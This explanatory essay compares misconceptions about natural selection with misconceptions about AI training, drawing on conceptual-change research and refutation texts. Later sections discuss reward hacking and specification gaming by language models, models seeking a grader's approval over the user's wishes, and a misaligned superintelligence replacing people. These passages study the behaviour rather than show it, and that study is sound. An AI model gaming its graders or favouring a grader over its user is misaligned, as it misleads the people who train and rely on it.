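In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use the difference between function and motive to argue that developers won't get the AI they want. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to warn against expecting that repeatedly selecting friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs.

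Soares briefly compared the two on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily, but people with the same taste later invented Oreos. What people pursued had differed only slightly from what was good for them, and new technology widened the difference. Soares therefore thinks the helpfulness of today's AI probably won't carry over to the future.

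The argument, in its usual form, has three steps:

1. Natural selection optimized people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, both directly and by helping relatives.
2. People did not come to want genetic fitness for its own sake.
3. So a model that developers optimize for some goal won't come to want that goal.

If the first two steps are right, they show that a trained system doesn't have to want what its training favoured. They don't show that it won't want it, or even that it usually won't. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the prediction of serious misalignment "barely justified". However, the argument doesn't depend on gradient descent being just like natural selection, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between them among the questions the chapter covers.

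**Was fitness the target?** *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* rejects the first step, using the example of a breeder who selects moths for light colour. The breeder starts with 120 copies of a gene for lightness and 80 of a gene for darkness. On average, each copy of the light gene leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitness, and they only measure how strongly the breeder selected for lightness, which was the actual target.

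On this view, natural selection, like training, favours particular traits, and the traits it favours keep changing. Factory soot gave dark moths an advantage in England, and light moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Selection also favoured people who cared for their children, and most people still care for theirs. If developers consistently reward the same thing, the human case might even be weak evidence that a model will come to want it.

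This is a good reason not to treat fitness as a single fixed target. But the problem with the Oreos remains, because people kept the taste for sugar that selection favoured and it led them to eat badly. A developer who wanted a healthy eater but trained a lover of sugar would have the same problem.

**Do people want genetic fitness?** *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether readers would agree to die if their atoms were then made into something that spread their genes as effectively as possible. Most people would presumably refuse. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that most people want many people like themselves to exist in the future, and counts this as wanting their genes to spread. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* looks at outcomes rather than desires, and argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by the standard of fitness.

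These claims are compatible, since people can want children, become very numerous and still turn down the bargain. Contraception is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* notes that people limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. So people may always have weighed children against other things they wanted. If so, the recent change looks less dramatic, but people never simply wanted as many descendants as possible.

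**Is training similar enough?** Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which an AI's abilities suddenly grow far beyond what its developers' safety methods can handle. Human abilities did grow suddenly by evolutionary standards, but Pope attributes this to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. Ordinary training already keeps what a model has learned, so it has no equivalent change to go through. This objection is mainly about the speed of progress, and a model that improves gradually could still have the wrong goals.

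Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from comparable cases, because one can usually find a mechanism that doesn't carry over. A commenter on the *Response* defends Pope by imagining a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. If the company does so for reasons that no other carmaker shares, its record is no evidence about other cars, however similar they look.

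Both points seem fair, so the answer depends on why people came to want things other than genetic fitness. One likely reason is that selection acts on results, and many different motives can produce the same results. The same is true of reinforcement learning. Another likely reason is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and so couldn't have wanted it. That reason doesn't apply to a language model that understands what its developers are asking for.

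*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes dog breeding as an alternative to the evolution analogy because breeders, like AI developers, choose the conditions and decide which traits to favour. Many of the resulting breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Training might work even better than breeding, since breeders have to wait for useful variation, while each gradient update adjusts the model's parameters directly. Even so, a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace us with better owners, and a model that understands human welfare won't necessarily care about it.

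Experiments on models are better evidence than any of these comparisons, and the results so far are mixed, as Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude shows.

### Do the mistakes have a common cause?

Someone who thinks giraffes grew long necks because they needed them might also think a model learns a trick because it needs it. Both beliefs could come from a general habit of explaining things by their purposes. No one appears to have measured this habit and beliefs about AI training in the same people, so the common cause is an inference.

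The indirect evidence comes from separate groups of people. Kelemen found that students who saw nature as an agent made more mistakes about natural selection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Spatola and colleagues, who found that people's animistic beliefs (roughly, that things other than people and animals have minds or spirits) affected how far they treated non-human things as human. People who see minds in nature might therefore be more likely to make mistakes about both evolution and AI. But thinking that a chatbot has a mind is different from misunderstanding how training shaped it. For example, someone could be sure that chatbots feel nothing and still believe that they pursue whatever developers rewarded.

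Other influences on how people see AI have little to do with purposes in nature. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), lonely people are more likely to treat things as human, and children and younger adults do so more than older adults. People also see more of a mind in a robot when they are trying to predict or explain what it does. These differences might affect beliefs about chatbots but not beliefs about giraffes.

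The language people hear could also produce similar mistakes about evolution and training. Biologists write that selection "favours" a trait, and AI researchers write that an agent "maximizes reward". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports Boyer's view that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires spread because they are easy to remember and pass on. People could pick up both mistakes this way even without an unusual tendency to see purposes.

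A single cause is unlikely to explain every pair in the table. Coley and colleagues linked purpose-based thinking, but not essentialist thinking, to mistakes about biology, so a common cause is more plausible for mistakes about need and motive than for the belief in a true self. The belief that programmers write a chatbot's rules by hand probably comes from what people know about ordinary software.

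The same habit can also lead to a false belief about nature and a true one about AI. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* describes how the design stance combines with human-centred thinking to produce the idea that everything in nature exists to serve people. Companies do build chatbots to serve people, so a test that only counted wrong answers about AI could miss the habit.

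A direct study would have to ask the same people about evolution and training and have them explain their answers. It could include statements such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize" and "the model learned to flatter people because it needed approval", along with false statements that mention no purpose. If people who accepted the first kind of statement also tended to accept the second, even after the researchers controlled for scientific knowledge and a general tendency to agree, it would be more likely that both mistakes come from a habit of assuming a purpose. The researchers could also give half the participants an account of training without words like "reward" and "goal", to separate this habit from the effect of language.

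## What has helped people give up mistaken ideas about evolution?

Several kinds of teaching have reduced mistakes about natural selection, including a picture book for young children and short texts that state outright which belief is wrong. None gets rid of the mistakes completely, and the old ideas seem to persist even in people who have learned the science well. Researchers who study this kind of learning, called conceptual change, disagree about why the old ideas are so hard to give up, and therefore about what a teacher should do.

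### Four theories of conceptual change

Suppose a student says that bacteria became resistant to an antibiotic because they needed to survive it. In 1982, Posner and colleagues compared such students to scientists whose theory has run into problems. They argued that people give up a central idea only if they are dissatisfied with it and have a replacement that they understand, find plausible and expect to be useful. A teacher should therefore start with something the student's idea can't explain. For example, an antibiotic often kills every bacterium in an infection, even though they all needed to survive. The teacher can then explain that resistance spreads only if some of the bacteria already have it.

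It can be hard to make students dissatisfied with a mistaken idea. *The Role of Teleological Thinking in Learning the Darwinian Model of Evolution* (González Galli and Meinardi, 2010) points out that assuming living things have what they need leads to many correct predictions, so everyday experience seems to confirm the assumption. A student can also explain away the dead bacteria by saying they didn't have enough time to adapt.

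The psychologist Michelene Chi thinks that students put natural selection in the wrong category. They treat it as a direct process, in which someone or something acts to bring about a result, like a builder putting up a wall. Natural selection is an emergent process, in which many separate events add up to a pattern without being directed towards it. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. Similarly, a population of beetles can turn brown while every beetle keeps its colour. If Chi is right, more facts about bacteria won't help much, because students will interpret them as examples of directed change. Teachers would need to explain emergent processes first and then present natural selection as one of them.

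Stella Vosniadou's theory comes from research on how children picture the Earth. Young children believe that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall down. When adults tell them that the Earth is round, some imagine a hollow ball with people standing on a flat floor inside it. Vosniadou calls these underlying beliefs a framework theory, and expects children to combine new facts with them in this way. A student who learns the word "mutation" may likewise start saying that bacteria mutate in order to become resistant, which sounds more scientific but repeats the same mistake. On this view, a teacher has to find the assumptions behind an answer and work on them over a long period.

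Andrea diSessa doubts that students have a theory to replace. On diSessa's account, intuitive knowledge consists of many small pieces, and the wording of a question affects which ones come to mind. One piece is the idea that more effort brings a bigger result, which works well for lifting weights but badly for explaining inheritance. The teacher's job is to help students use each piece where it applies and to build on the useful ones. For example, students already know that a sieve sorts sand from gravel without any intention, and a teacher can use this to explain natural selection.

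If Vosniadou is right, students should make much the same mistake from one question to the next, whereas if diSessa is right, their answers should shift with the wording, as those of the Greek ninth-graders did. But the same few mistakes turn up in many countries and at many ages, which is easier to explain if they come from something fairly stable. Both theories could be true, since a student might be sure that animals change when they need to but improvise an answer about where new traits come from.

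### Do the old ideas go away?

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked in a conference paper, *Ghosts of Theories Past*, what happens to people's first theories of nature when they learn scientific ones. They reported a test of this question in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). According to Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements about subjects including astronomy, genetics and evolution, while the researchers measured their speed and accuracy. The intuitive answer matched the scientific one for about half of the statements and conflicted with it for the rest.

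For example, the Moon goes around the Earth, and it looks that way from the ground. The Earth goes around the Sun, but from the ground the Sun seems to be the one that moves. Adults made more mistakes about the second statement, and even those who answered correctly took longer, which suggests that learning astronomy had not erased their childhood belief. The same pattern appeared across subjects, including evolution.

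The students may have answered more slowly because they had learned some of the science badly, but that can't easily explain a similar result about floating. Adults know that wood floats and lead sinks, but they take longer to say which of two balls is more likely to float when the wooden one is large and the lead one small. The idea that bigger things sink seems to interfere, though hardly any of them would defend it. Poor learning also can't easily explain why the physical scientists, who had far more training than college students, accepted more false purpose-based explanations when hurried.

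In an article from Occidental College, where the research took place, Shtulman says scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions. The experiments measure speed and errors, so they show that something from the earlier way of thinking still interferes, but not that a complete childhood theory is still there. A few surviving pieces of the kind diSessa describes could also slow people down.

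Some psychologists therefore describe conceptual change as adding a new explanation to an old one that remains useful elsewhere. Purposes do explain many human actions, such as walking into the kitchen to get a glass of water. Someone who stopped explaining things by purposes would find other people much harder to understand, and would not understand natural selection any better.

A student who has learned natural selection may still find it natural to think that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them. Teaching has worked if the student reliably notices that such thoughts are wrong and uses natural selection instead, including in unfamiliar cases and months later. A student who slips when tired or hurried hasn't necessarily failed to learn, but probably needs more practice.

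### Texts that say what is wrong

A refutation text states a mistaken belief, says it is wrong and explains the correct account. One about antibiotics might begin: "Many people think that an antibiotic makes each bacterium change so that it can survive. This is wrong. A few bacteria were already resistant before the drug arrived." An ordinary textbook passage gives only the correct account, so a student can read it without noticing that it contradicts what they believe.

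*The Effectiveness of Refutation Text in Confronting Scientific Misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025), the largest meta-analysis of refutation texts, combined 76 studies with a total of 10,265 people. Each study compared a refutation text with another text on the same subject. The refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.47). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical reader of the refutation text would do better than about 64% of those who read the other text. The effect on inaccurate beliefs was about the same size, though only ten studies measured it.

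That benefit is modest, but adding a few sentences to a textbook takes little effort. The texts worked about as well in the life sciences (0.43) as in other subjects, and their effects weren't clearly smaller for controversial topics such as evolution and climate change. Danielson and colleagues also found no sign that refutations commonly strengthen the mistaken belief.

They conclude that refutation texts work consistently across settings, but that seems too strong. By their own estimate, the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, so some texts may not help, or may even do harm. None of the 26 characteristics they examined, such as the length of the text or the reader's level of education, explained the differences. Nobody yet knows why some texts work better than others, and the average effect is a poor guide to how well any particular text will work.

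The effect may also look larger than it is because researchers seem to publish their more successful experiments more often. In an earlier meta-analysis of 33 studies, the average effect was 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in dissertations and theses. Danielson and colleagues searched harder for unpublished work and found a smaller gap, 0.39 for published studies and 0.31 for unpublished ones, so selective publication probably doesn't account for most of the effect.

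The benefit doesn't seem to fade quickly. Danielson and colleagues found no relation between the size of the effect and the delay before the test. But few researchers have waited long enough to learn much about lasting change. Of the 44 comparisons in the earlier meta-analysis, 17 used a same-day test and only two used a test more than a month later. In one study that Danielson and colleagues cite, refuting myths about autism worked at first, but the effect wore off, even among people who knew a lot about autism. In another, on a different subject, the advantage remained after six months.

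Refutations may help because they bring the mistaken idea and the correct one to mind together, so the reader notices the conflict and later remembers the correction along with the mistake. That would fit the evidence that old ideas survive. In one experiment, people read both refutations and ordinary texts and rated how much each surprised them. The refutations reduced belief in the misconceptions more, both immediately and two weeks later, and greater surprise was associated with a greater change in belief. The analysis of surprise was exploratory, so it is only weak evidence about the cause.

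A meta-analysis of biology teaching experiments found that methods aimed at conceptual change worked much better than traditional teaching, and that refutation texts were the most effective single method. But the results depended heavily on how many students were in each study and which studies were published. The methods worked best for simpler subjects, such as the heart and blood vessels, and many of the studies tested only superficial learning. The large average effect therefore doesn't mean that a similar lesson on natural selection would work as well.

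### A storybook for young children

Most people first learn about natural selection in secondary school, after ten years or more of explaining animals in terms of purposes. Kelemen and colleagues have tried teaching it much earlier, with a picture book called *How the Piloses Evolved Skinny Noses*.

The piloses are invented animals that look like anteaters and eat insects. Most have wide noses, but a few have thin ones. When the climate turns very hot, the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels, where only the thin-nosed piloses can reach them. Those piloses are healthier, live longer and have more young, and over many generations thin noses become common. The book never suggests that the animals want or try to change. It also has the smaller noses succeed, because children tend to assume that animals evolve to be bigger and better.

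In the first studies, researchers read the book to children one at a time and asked them questions as they read. Children aged seven and eight could then explain how other invented animals had changed, and could still do so three months later.

A later study tested whether ordinary teachers could get similar results with whole classes. Six teachers in Massachusetts used the book with 12 classes of second- and third-graders, usually aged seven to nine. Four had attended a training session of two to three hours, and they briefed the other two. Over two or three days, the children took a written test, heard the story and acted it out. Each child played a pilose with a wide or thin nose and collected offspring according to how well it had eaten, and the class counted the wide and thin noses in each generation. The children then took a second test about a different animal. Of the 272 children,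 220 completed enough of both tests for the researchers to score them.

| What the child could do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knew too few of the basic facts | 85% | 32% |
| Knew the facts but explained the change wrongly | 14% | 15% |
| Explained that animals with the useful trait survived more often | 2% | 21% |
| Also explained that they had more young | 0% | 28% |
| Also explained that this went on for many generations | 0% | 4% |

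The scoring was strict, since a single misconception anywhere in the test kept a child out of the last three rows. The share of children who expressed any misconception fell from 85% to 23%, and the share who openly explained the change by a purpose or need fell from 28% to 7%.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. Retesting probably explains little of it, because almost none of the children could explain natural selection at first and more than half could a few days later. It is harder to tell which part of the lesson worked, because every class both heard the story and acted it out.

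The second test was also quite similar to the lesson. In the story, the insects move into narrow tunnels and the animals' noses get thinner. In the tests, melons start growing only on the highest branches and tails get longer, or fish move to the bottom of a river and arms get longer. A child could do well by learning that when food moves out of reach, the animals that can still get it have more young. That is a good example of natural selection, but the test doesn't show whether the child could explain camouflage or resistance to a drug. The researchers also didn't test these classes again later, so the three-month result applies only to the version in which a researcher worked with each child.

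The study also tested Kelemen's suspicion that purpose-based ideas are particularly hard to correct when a student has added a mechanism to them, such as stretching. Children who initially gave purpose-based explanations learned as much as those with other misconceptions. Of those who had added a mechanism, 60% reached a correct explanation, compared with 73% of those who hadn't, but the group without a mechanism contained only 11 children, so the difference may be due to chance.

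There are at least two possible reasons why purpose-based thinking didn't hold the children back. The children who thought this way started out knowing more biological facts than those with other misconceptions, which may have helped them, although the researchers tried to allow for this. The other children may also have been thinking about purposes without saying so. A child who writes that the animals' arms "grew longer" might think it too obvious to add that this was so the animals could reach the fish.

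The storybook results don't quite fit the theory of Posner and colleagues, since the lesson relied mainly on a clear causal story and did little to make children dissatisfied with their own explanations. But many of the children may not have had a settled explanation to give up. If so, the same approach might work less well with adults, who have had longer to become confident in their explanations.

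### Challenging purpose-based thinking directly

With older students, teachers can discuss purpose-based thinking openly. In 1995, Jensen and Finley reported that students in an introductory biology course gave fewer purpose-based explanations after lessons that included historical ideas such as Lamarck's.

A more recent study took place in a semester-long course on evolution and human health at the University of North Carolina Asheville. The professor explained teleological reasoning and compared purpose-based accounts of the giraffe's neck, walking on two legs and the growth of the human brain with accounts based on natural selection. In three weekly quizzes, students picked out faulty purpose-based statements and rewrote them. They also looked for such statements in the readings, in each other's comments and in what the professor said.

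Some of the statements the students found were acceptable. One of the books said that adaptations "evolve to" promote health only when this helps an individual have more surviving offspring. Some students objected to the wording, but the class concluded that the author was describing natural selection correctly. When a student said that early humans began walking upright so that they could save energy, the class decided that this did treat evolution as having a goal.

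The researchers tested 48 students at the beginning and end of the course. They used the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection and scored six of its 20 questions separately because those questions included purpose-based answer choices.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false purpose-based statements (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.20 |
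| Inventory questions with purpose-based answers (out of 6) | 2.15 | 3.54 | +0.76 |
| Other inventory questions (out of 14) | 9.00 | 10.27 | +0.48 |

All but two students agreed less with the purpose-based statements by the end of the course. The improvement in general understanding was smaller and less even, and 11 students scored lower on those questions at the end. After the course, students who agreed less with purpose-based statements still tended to understand natural selection better, but the link was weaker than before. It disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors, including how well the students had understood natural selection at the start.

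A group of 26 students in the same professor's physiology course showed no significant change on any of the measures, so the improvement in the evolution course didn't come just from taking a biology course or from taking the tests twice. But the physiology course didn't teach evolution, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from discussing purpose-based thinking or from spending a semester on evolution. To find out, the professor would have to teach the evolution course both with and without the discussions.

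The exercises also make some of the large fall in agreement unsurprising. Students had practised spotting purpose-based statements for a semester, and then rated a list of them for a professor who they knew disapproved of the faulty ones. The researchers collected the answers anonymously, which reduces the pressure to please the professor but doesn't remove it. Agreement is an imperfect measure of belief, since a student may agree that "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" because trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it. The second test came at the end of the course, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

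The students' written comments in the tenth week show that at least 69% had never come across the idea of teleological reasoning before the course. 84% said they now used it less or were more aware of it, but 71% still found it easier to think of evolution as having a purpose. One wrote, "I'm still slipping and it seems like everyone in this class does as well." This is what one would expect if the students had learned to overrule an old habit without losing it.

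### Should teachers try to eliminate purpose-based thinking?

Many science teachers have wanted students to stop explaining nature by purposes altogether, and some forbid expressions like "in order to". González Galli and Meinardi argue that eliminating such explanations is impossible and undesirable. They call purpose-based thinking an obstacle to learning natural selection, but they don't see it as only a hindrance.

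Asking what a trait is good for can lead to a correct explanation. A biologist who sees a green grasshopper might ask what the colour is for, guess that it hides the insect from birds, and then test whether birds catch fewer green ones. The philosopher Michael Ruse goes further, arguing that biologists can't explain adaptations without first looking at them as if someone had designed them. The question is useful even if Ruse is wrong, but it misleads people when they assume that every trait must have a use, or that the use brought the trait into existence.

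A ban on certain phrases may also hide the problem. A student who learns not to write "in order to" can still believe that the bacteria changed because they needed to, and the teacher will no longer hear about it. González Galli and Meinardi therefore want students to say what they think and then examine it. They suggest several exercises:

- Students rewrite the claim that nature gave llamas thick coats to protect them from the cold, this time without mentioning a purpose.
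- They discuss what "polar bears turned white in order to camouflage in the snow" would mean if a Darwinian biologist said it, and what it would mean coming from a relative who knows little biology.
- They compare the origin of sonar in submarines, which engineers designed, with the origin of echolocation in bats.
- They write an explanation of resistance to insecticides before the lessons, and look for purpose-based ideas in it afterwards.

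Teachers should then move on to harder and less familiar cases, because the old way of thinking often comes back in them.

The aim of all this is "metacognitive vigilance", as *A possible progression hypothesis for metacognitive vigilance of intuitive teleological thinking* (Cupo, González Galli and Soto, 2025) calls it. Students need to know what purpose-based thinking is, recognize its various forms, and use natural selection to judge whether it is acceptable in a particular case. "Gazelles evolved to be faster and so escape their predators" might be acceptable if the speaker means that faster gazelles left more offspring. "Gazelles mutated to become faster" is wrong on any reading, because mutations don't occur in response to a need.

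This approach demands a lot of students and teachers. A student who doesn't yet understand natural selection can't use it to judge a sentence about gazelles, and may find a simple rule against purposes easier to follow. Teachers also have to understand the difference, and many share their students' misconceptions. Even people who know about their own habits of thought may not be able to control them.

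In *Enhancing Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in The Context of Evolution*, Hartelt and Martens (2024), biology education researchers at the University of Kassel, tested two activities meant to help students regulate their intuitive thinking. In one, students checked their own written explanations against a list of intuitive and scientific ideas. One student had written that the cheetah "had to change in such a way that it became more competitive", and correctly marked this as goal-directed. In the other, students learned why purpose-based explanations suit some situations, such as human actions, but not the evolution of a trait. Some students did one activity, some did both, and a comparison group did neither.

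Students who checked their own work used more scientific ideas afterwards, but no fewer intuitive ones. Those who learned when intuitive explanations are appropriate used more scientific ideas and fewer intuitive ones. They also became better at spotting misleading wording and more often reported holding back an intuitive thought. A follow-up test still showed benefits.

Hartelt and Martens report in *Students’ knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution* that students who did the activities understood evolution better, even though some of them spent less time on the scientific content than the comparison group. This is better evidence that discussing students' intuitions helps than the North Carolina course provides, because both groups in this study were learning about evolution.

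*Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions*, which reports an experiment with 602 upper secondary students, suggests that checking one's own work helped less because it made the task more mentally demanding, which cancelled out part of the benefit. Learning when intuitive explanations are appropriate didn't add to the mental demand. Finding mistakes in their own explanations made students' confidence more accurate without reducing it overall. Students who were already used to thinking about their own ideas found the work less demanding, so the exercise might become more effective if teachers repeated it over a longer course. *Promoting Metacognitive Awareness and Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in Evolution Education* (Hartelt and Martens, 2025) recommends adding both activities to ordinary lessons on evolution.

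They also advise teachers not to try to "erase" or debunk students' intuitions. The experiment supports teaching students when an intuition applies, but it doesn't show that debunking is worse, because the comparison group studied only the scientific content. The research on refutation texts suggests that telling people plainly that a belief is wrong usually helps a little. A teacher could do both by saying that need doesn't explain why bacteria become resistant, but does explain why a thirsty person goes to the kitchen.

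## How could mistaken ideas about training be corrected?

Educators have begun to test lessons on how AI models learn, and some of these lessons have reduced mistakes about language models. But in the trials published in 2025 and 2026, researchers don't appear to have asked people what they think a trained model wants. Nobody appears to have run a trial of refutation texts about AI training either. The existing lessons can still show what a correction might look like and how it might go wrong.

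### Lessons on how models learn

For homework, Pope and Tedre had their 162 first-year students train a small language model in a web browser. The students chose a text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare's works, and watched the output turn from random characters into increasingly coherent text. The share who blamed the training data for wrong or strange text rose from 13% before the homework to 38% after it. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated its answer into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

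There was no comparison group, and the homework had just drawn the students' attention to training data. Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. That is true of a model trained on Shakespeare for a few minutes, but it probably explains few of a commercial chatbot's mistakes. The activity also involved no grader and no reward, so it couldn't have done much to correct the belief that models want reward.

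Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) included reward in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They randomly assigned 274 American adults either to watch a short video on the history of AI or to spend about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated example answers, and then chose between pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked. In one task, the example suggested that New York had once been considered the US capital. Players then had to name the capital, and the game counted "New York" as correct to show how a model can learn errors from its data.

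Afterwards, the players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for those who had watched the video. They were also less likely to go along with a persuasive chatbot, for example by donating money (48% against 59%). But their literacy ratings didn't explain this difference, and self-ratings measure only how much people think they understand. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students who rated themselves higher tended to do worse on five factual questions (a correlation of −0.39), though this could easily have been chance.

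The game might even encourage the belief that models want reward. Players see their reward change after each choice and try to increase it, whereas a model in training doesn't normally see its reward. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the game has this effect. A different version could hide the reward from the player and make high-scoring answers come up more often in later rounds.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. Two days later, the students who had attended and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The workshop improved how students managed their use of the chatbot, but that is little evidence of what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

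Research on people who watch robots learn bears more directly on beliefs about goals. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed 816 statements by people who had observed reinforcement learning agents, such as a simulated cleaning robot. Many observers mistook exploration for aimlessness or concluded that the robot wasn't learning. Others inferred a goal from what they saw. One wrote that "avoiding furniture is clearly a primary goal". Another thought the robot was "just kinda doing stuff until something works". Hilpert and colleagues count this last statement as underestimating the robot, although it describes early reinforcement learning fairly accurately.

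Their proposed remedy is a signal that tells observers when the robot has learned something. It is the average size, over the last few steps, of the robot's prediction error:

δ = r + γ · Q(next) − Q(now)

Here r is the reward for the current step, Q is the robot's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose all the robot's estimates are 0 and it then cleans a patch of dirt worth 0.5. The error is 0.5, and with a step size of 0.1, its estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.05. On its next attempt the robot will still wander at first, because its estimates for earlier moves haven't changed, so an observer would see no progress even though the estimate for the cleaning move has risen.

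Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal only in simulation, so it isn't known whether it would help people, and it could mislead them. If a reward is randomly 0 or 1, the robot's estimate settles near 0.5 and its error stays at about 0.5, even though there is nothing left to learn. Hilpert and colleagues also present the signal as an "Aha!" moment, so people who used to think the robot wasn't learning might start to think it has sudden realizations.

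Any lesson can replace one mistake with another. For example, fewer German ninth-graders accepted a correct statement about how ChatGPT learns after the three-hour workshop than before it. Researchers testing a lesson therefore need to check for new mistakes as well as the ones it was meant to correct.

### What happened to Turner's essay

Some writers on AI alignment think the vocabulary is part of the problem. Turner gives the example of his 2022 essay, which argued that reinforcement learning wouldn't produce systems that mainly pursue their reward signal. By 2025, "reward hacking" by language models was common, and readers asked him whether this had proved the essay wrong.

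These models' behavior hadn't refuted the essay, because they were almost always gaming specifications, and the essay contained no predictions about that. Yet Turner almost agreed with these readers. He had drafted a post conceding that some of the predictions had failed when he remembered what the essay was about.

Turner blames the word "reward". In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined "reward hacking" broadly enough to cover both finding unintended solutions and tampering with the reward itself. Turner thinks if people had said "models game specifications a lot", few would have seen any conflict with the essay.

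Some evidence from before the confusion arose suggests that Turner didn't reinterpret the 2022 essay to protect it. John Wentworth had objected that Turner's account of how to train an AI to care about diamonds didn't explain why the AI wouldn't game the specification. Turner often cited the essay but didn't cite it in reply, which would be odd if Turner had thought it covered specification gaming.

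The case suggests that when two ideas share a word, people can confuse them in memory even if they once understood the difference. Names with no word in common, such as "specification gaming" and "seeking the grader's approval", would therefore be safer.

However, one case can't show how common this confusion is or that the word caused it. Some readers may have had a better reason for their question, since a model that cheats for a high score is at least some evidence that it cares about the score. Others may have remembered only that the essay was reassuring about reinforcement learning. To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask people to read the essay and, a few weeks later, a news story about a cheating model. The story would use the term "reward hacking" for half of the readers and "specification gaming" for the other half, and everyone would then say whether it contradicts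 the essay.

### Would different words help?

Turner's essay suggested replacing "reward" with the more neutral term "cognition-updater", which avoids the idea of a treat that the model wants. But the term is slightly inaccurate, because a reward equal to its baseline updates nothing. It also implies that training always changes some kind of thought, when training may only strengthen a habit such as running to the right.

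"Score" is simpler, though it may make people think of a player who wants to win. One could use "score" for the grader's number and "multiplier" for what is left after subtracting the baseline. Neutral words could also lead to the opposite mistake, because someone who learns only about multipliers may not realize that a model could have ideas about what earns a high score.

Describing training as selection also avoids suggesting that the model receives a treat. Apollo Research asks why "some model traits become more common" during training, without assuming anything about what the model wants. But people could then mistakenly think that whatever training selected for must be the model's goal. Many biology students take "selection favours" to mean that nature makes choices, so people may misread similar statements about AI, though this is an extrapolation from evolution teaching. Apollo Research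 also writes of training "pressures", which some people might take to mean that a model under pressure tries harder.

Betley recommends talking about cognitive patterns, which avoids the assumption that a single goal explains everything a model does. A coding model might have one pattern that predicts what the grader will check and another that closes brackets, and training could strengthen both.

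People may mistake a label for an explanation. For example, "It flattered the user because its flattery pattern was active" adds nothing to the observation that the model flattered the user. Researchers could in principle do better with the definition Betley uses, which measures a pattern's influence by how differently the model would act without it. But they would have to find the pattern and switch it off, which they often can't do yet.

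In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) asks people to be clearer about whether a change in training affects a model's actions or its motivations, and warns that effects on motivations are hard to predict. For example, developers may try to make a model treat cheating as following instructions, so that training doesn't strengthen a desire for reward. Puria points out that this might strengthen that desire anyway.

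The distinction between actions and motivation is probably the easiest to use in ordinary conversation. "They trained it to stop threatening people" describes a change in the model's actions, and further evidence about its motivation is needed to conclude that "it no longer wants to threaten people." The drawback is that people may start to look for a motivation behind every action, including mere habits.

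Nobody seems to have tested any of these changes on readers. New words also can't replace an explanation of the mechanism, since a person could say "score" instead of "reward" and still think the model must want a high score.

### A sample refutation text

A refutation text for "the model was rewarded, so it wants reward" might read:

Training an AI model with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want rewards, though many people think it must. During training, the model writes an answer and a grader gives it a score, called the reward. A program then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that answer more likely if the score is above a reference level, such as the average score of other answers, and less likely if it is below. The model doesn't normally see the score, and the program works the same way whether or not the model wants anything. Some models may still learn to seek high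 scores. A model can know about graders from the text it has read, and if working out what the grader likes helps it score well, training can strengthen that habit. Researchers can test for this by checking what a model does when it believes that the grader wants one thing and the user wants another. If it keeps siding with the grader in many kinds of task, it is probably seeking the grader's approval. Neither a high score nor cheating is enough on its own to show this.

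The text states the belief and immediately says that the reasoning is wrong. Some evidence supports being this direct. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people read language models' responses to false statements. Among English and German speakers, only responses that explicitly refuted the statement reliably changed people's beliefs in the right direction. Even after those responses, only 47% of the English speakers' ratings and 44% of the German speakers' marked the false statements as inaccurate, compared with about 29% in both languages after indirect responses.

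Unlike most refutation texts about evolution, the sample rejects only the reasoning behind a statement, because "This model wants reward" may be true of a particular model. A teacher can reject the whole statement "Bacteria became resistant because they needed to," since it is false of all bacteria. Readers could find the narrower correction harder to follow, and the research on evolution doesn't show whether they would remember that only the reasoning was rejected.

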